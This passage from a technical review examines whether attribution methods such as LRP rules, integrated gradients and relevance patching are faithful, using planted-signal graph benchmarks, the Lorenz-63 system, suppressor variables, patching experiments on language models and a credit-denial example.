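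| Planted signal | LRP, epsilon | Integrated gradients | Gradient | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub and its neighbours | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Pathway | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Cascade | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

GNNExplainer searches for a small part of the graph that is enough to preserve the prediction. In the pathway and cascade graphs, 5 of the 12 nodes carried the signal, so spreading the attribution evenly across all nodes would score 0.42. The gradient and GNNExplainer scored only slightly higher.

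One reason to doubt that the ranking measures faithfulness is that the planted nodes also have large values. In the hub graphs, the centre was set to 0.8 and its neighbours to a magnitude of 2, while the average magnitude of a noise value is about 0.24. In a ten-node graph containing a hub with four neighbours, a method that ignored the network and reported the magnitude of each value would put 88% of its attribution on the planted nodes, only slightly less than the epsilon rule's 92%. Methods that multiply by the input therefore start with a large advantage over the plain gradient.

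Second, the networks apply the same weights at every node, so they can distinguish nodes only by their values and their place in the graph. The noise in the other nodes probably affects the output a little. If so, a faithful method should give those nodes some relevance, and a score of 100% could be too high.

The epsilon rule's results also differ between the two experiments. It put 72% of its attribution on the planted nodes of a pathway in this one, but at least 93% in the comparison of rules. The experiments probably used different networks, because accuracy on the single-node task was perfect in one and about 80% in the other. The gap between the epsilon and z+ rules is large enough that it may well be real, but if the 72% figure is more reliable, the gap is smaller than the comparison of rules alone suggests.

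The same paper applied the methods to a network that detects breast cancer from gene activity and used known cancer genes as the reference. Relevance from the epsilon rule was enriched 1.6 to 2.9 times around four of these genes, compared with 4.4 to 11.2 times for integrated gradients. But when the paper ranked all genes, those near the known cancer genes tended to rank below the others under both methods, with areas under the curve of about 0.4 and 0.3, where 0.5 is chance. These results don't show which method is more faithful, because the network may detect tumours from other genes.

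*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* takes its reference from the known equations of the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified physical model of convection with three variables. The study trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the system's state a short time ahead, which it did almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999). The equations give the true derivative of the future state with respect to the present one. Multiplying that derivative by the present state gives a physical counterpart of gradient × input, and averaging the derivative along a path from a baseline gives a counterpart of integrated gradients.

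These references describe the atmosphere-like system and are computed without the network. The study found that the network's explanations could differ most from the references in places where its forecasts were best. This can happen because a network can be accurate and still have the wrong derivatives. For example, adding 0.01 · sin(100x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 1. A faithful method should report the network's wrong derivatives, but a comparison with the physics would count that correct report as an error.

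The study also compared LRP with gradient × input, which LRP-0 computes exactly, on the same network. This comparison does test the rules. With the epsilon rule in every layer, the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient × input, and switching to the gamma rule in the second-to-last layer gave the same correlation. Using α = 1, β = 0 in that layer alone lowered the correlation to 0.68.

### Inputs that only remove noise

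Planted answers can even favour the less faithful of two methods. Take again the network that subtracts one measurement from another to remove noise:

x₁ = signal + noise, x₂ = noise, f = x₁ − x₂

Statisticians call an input like x₂, which is useful only for removing noise, a suppressor variable. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 2, the inputs are (3, 2) and the output is 1. Because the function is linear, leave-one-out, the Shapley value and integrated gradients all give (3, −2) with a zero baseline, and LRP-0 gives the same result.

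A benchmark that treats x₁ as the location of the signal would mark the relevance of x₂ as a mistake:

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Share of absolute relevance on x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | −2 | 60% |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 75% |
| z+ | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The z+ rule gets a perfect result because it discards negative terms. Its score of 0 for x₂ is wrong, because the network would output 3 instead of 1 if x₂ were missing. More noise makes the correct scores look worse. With a noise of 10, they are (11, −10), and only 52% of the relevance falls on x₁.

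Someone looking for genes that cause a disease may prefer the z+ result, since x₂ would be a false lead. Someone checking why the network failed when a sensor broke needs the −2. Both uses are reasonable, but only the second concerns contributions to the output. A benchmark can avoid the ambiguity by ensuring that every input that could help the network counts as part of the answer. This is difficult when inputs share noise, as they do in most photographs and recordings.

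### Patching activations in language models

Researchers who study the internal workings of language models use a more direct test called activation patching. They run a model on one prompt, replace one component's activation with its value from a second prompt, and record how the output changes. This measures the component's effect by intervention, but it requires a separate run for every component.

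Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the output. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient from LRP, namely a component's relevance divided by its activation:

estimated effect = (activation in second prompt − activation in first prompt) · R/a

They call this relevance patching. One of the co-authors, Neel Nanda, introduced attribution patching in 2022.

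When the total input to a single GELU is 1, its gradient is 1.083 and its LRP coefficient is 0.841. If the second prompt changes the total to −1, the output falls by 1. Attribution patching predicts a fall of 2.17 and relevance patching predicts 1.68, which is closer but still far off. If the second prompt changes the total to 0, relevance patching is exact.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested eight models on sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives an object to the other, whom the model has to name. They paired each prompt with a second one that swaps the two names and keeps every other word. For 100 such pairs, they correlated each method's estimates with the results of activation patching for the attention layers, the fully connected blocks between them (MLPs), and the residual stream, the running sum that the skip connections carry through the model. Each cell gives the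 correlation for attribution patching first and relevance patching second.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |

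Relevance patching did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across all eight models. The exception is the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small. The widest gap, between 0.006 and 0.956, is the one quoted in the paper's abstract. The gap for MLP outputs on Gemma2-2B is only 0.04.

The result for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, deserves more attention than the paper gives it. A linear function of the relevance patching scores would account for only 30% to 39% of the variation in the measured effects. The smaller Qwen2-0.5B has the same design, and its correlations were 0.92 to 0.98, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the drop. If size explains it, the method may be weakest on large models, where people most need a shortcut.

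The experiment supports only the rules it used. It applied LRP-0 to the linear layers and treated the denominator in the normalizations as a constant. Attention had no special rule, so the ordinary gradient passed through the softmax. The correlations are therefore not evidence for the gamma rule or the z+ rule, and they don't help decide between CP-LRP and AttnLRP.

In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for small sets of internal features that let Pythia-70M match verbs to their subjects. They kept only the selected features active and measured how much of the model's performance remained. This is an insertion test on features instead of words. The sets from relevance patching did about as well as those from integrated gradients, which needed ten integration steps.

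### Independent results and the step to inputs

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared relevance patching with a method that averages gradients between the two prompts, using six tasks and five models, including Gemma2-2B. The two methods' scores for attention heads and MLP blocks had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The sets of components they selected as most important for a task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. The gradient method's selections for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method affected which components were selected more than the choice of task did.

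This comparison limits how closely both methods can match activation patching, though it doesn't show which one is closer. If two rankings both have a rank correlation of r with a third, their correlation with each other is at least 2r² − 1. The two methods' rankings have a correlation of only 0.36, so they can't both have a correlation above 0.82 with activation patching. At least one of the methods is therefore less accurate on these models than relevance patching was on most of the earlier ones.

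Li and Subramani also switched off the selected components and compared the damage with that from switching off a random set of the same size and type. Switching off the selected components did more damage on most tasks. But switching off components selected for a different task reduced accuracy nearly as much, with a difference of 5.4 percentage points for relevance patching and 0.7 for the gradient method. Without this second comparison, both methods would have passed the deletion test, even though much of what they found was important across tasks.

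Even strong agreement between estimated and measured effects inside a model wouldn't show that the relevance of its input words is correct. When two prompts differ only in two swapped names, all other words have the same input activations in both. Their measured effect at the input is therefore zero, as is their estimated effect under any method, so the experiment can't show what those words contribute. Relevance also passes through more layers to reach the inputs than to reach most components, which gives errors more chances to build up.

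The intervention is different too. Patching substitutes one realistic activation for another, while leave-one-out removes a word. A normalization that divides two activations by their length shows how much this can matter. Starting from (3, 4), the first output is 0.6:

| New activations | Actual change in first output | Attribution patching | Relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
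| (3, 0) | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0 |
| (6, 8) | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

Treating the denominator as constant gives the exact result in the first row because swapping the values leaves the length unchanged. Two prompts with swapped names probably also produce activations of similar length, which would favour relevance patching in the test above. In the second row, one activation is removed, and the rule captures none of the effect. In real models the error for a single activation is much smaller, but removing a word changes many activations at once.

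### Criteria that rank explanations in opposite orders

Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common criteria for faithfulness can rank the same two heatmaps differently. The criteria are infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The last two depend only on the highest-ranked inputs. Sufficiency is the drop in output when only those inputs remain, and should be low. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those inputs are removed, and should be high.

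Their example has four inputs, all switched on, and an output of 20. Switching off one input lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1. They compare three explanations and let the last two criteria use the top two inputs of each:

| Scores of the four inputs | Infidelity (low) | Sufficiency (low) | Comprehensiveness (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
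| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one criterion. The first consists of the exact leave-one-out scores and has no infidelity, because that test removes one input at a time. It comes last on the other two criteria because its top two inputs alone produce an output of only 1. Switching on an input never lowers the function's output, but the inputs interact. Something similar may have happened with BERT on long film reviews, where the exact leave-one-out scores did less than half as well as CP-LRP on a deletion test.

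Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a shared but incomplete requirement. Everyone agrees that an explanation should be accurate about the model, but a list of scores can be interpreted in several ways. It could mean that the output depends on the top inputs, that those inputs are enough to produce the output, or that each score predicts the effect of a removal. The choice of criterion should then depend on how the explanation will be used. This seems right, and it also means that averaging several criteria into one grade, as some searches for LRP settings do, combines measures of different properties.

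Their main example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which must state the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value divides the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice listing the two largest contributions would include only the missed payments and the inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors.

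The choice of LRP rule would decide the same question without anyone stating it. A ReLU network can compute this score as

f = 4 · ReLU(a + b − 1) + 3c + 2.5d

where each input is 1 if the factor is present. With all four present, LRP-0 gives 4 to each of the two interacting factors and −4 to the bias, which matches leave-one-out. The z+ rule gives them 2 each, which matches the Shapley value. The two rules would therefore send the applicant different reasons. LRP-0 isn't always the more helpful one, either. If the penalty of 4 applied when either factor was present, so that f contained 4 · (1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)) instead, LRP-0 would give both factors zero, and the notice would leave out a penalty that the applicant could remove by correcting both.
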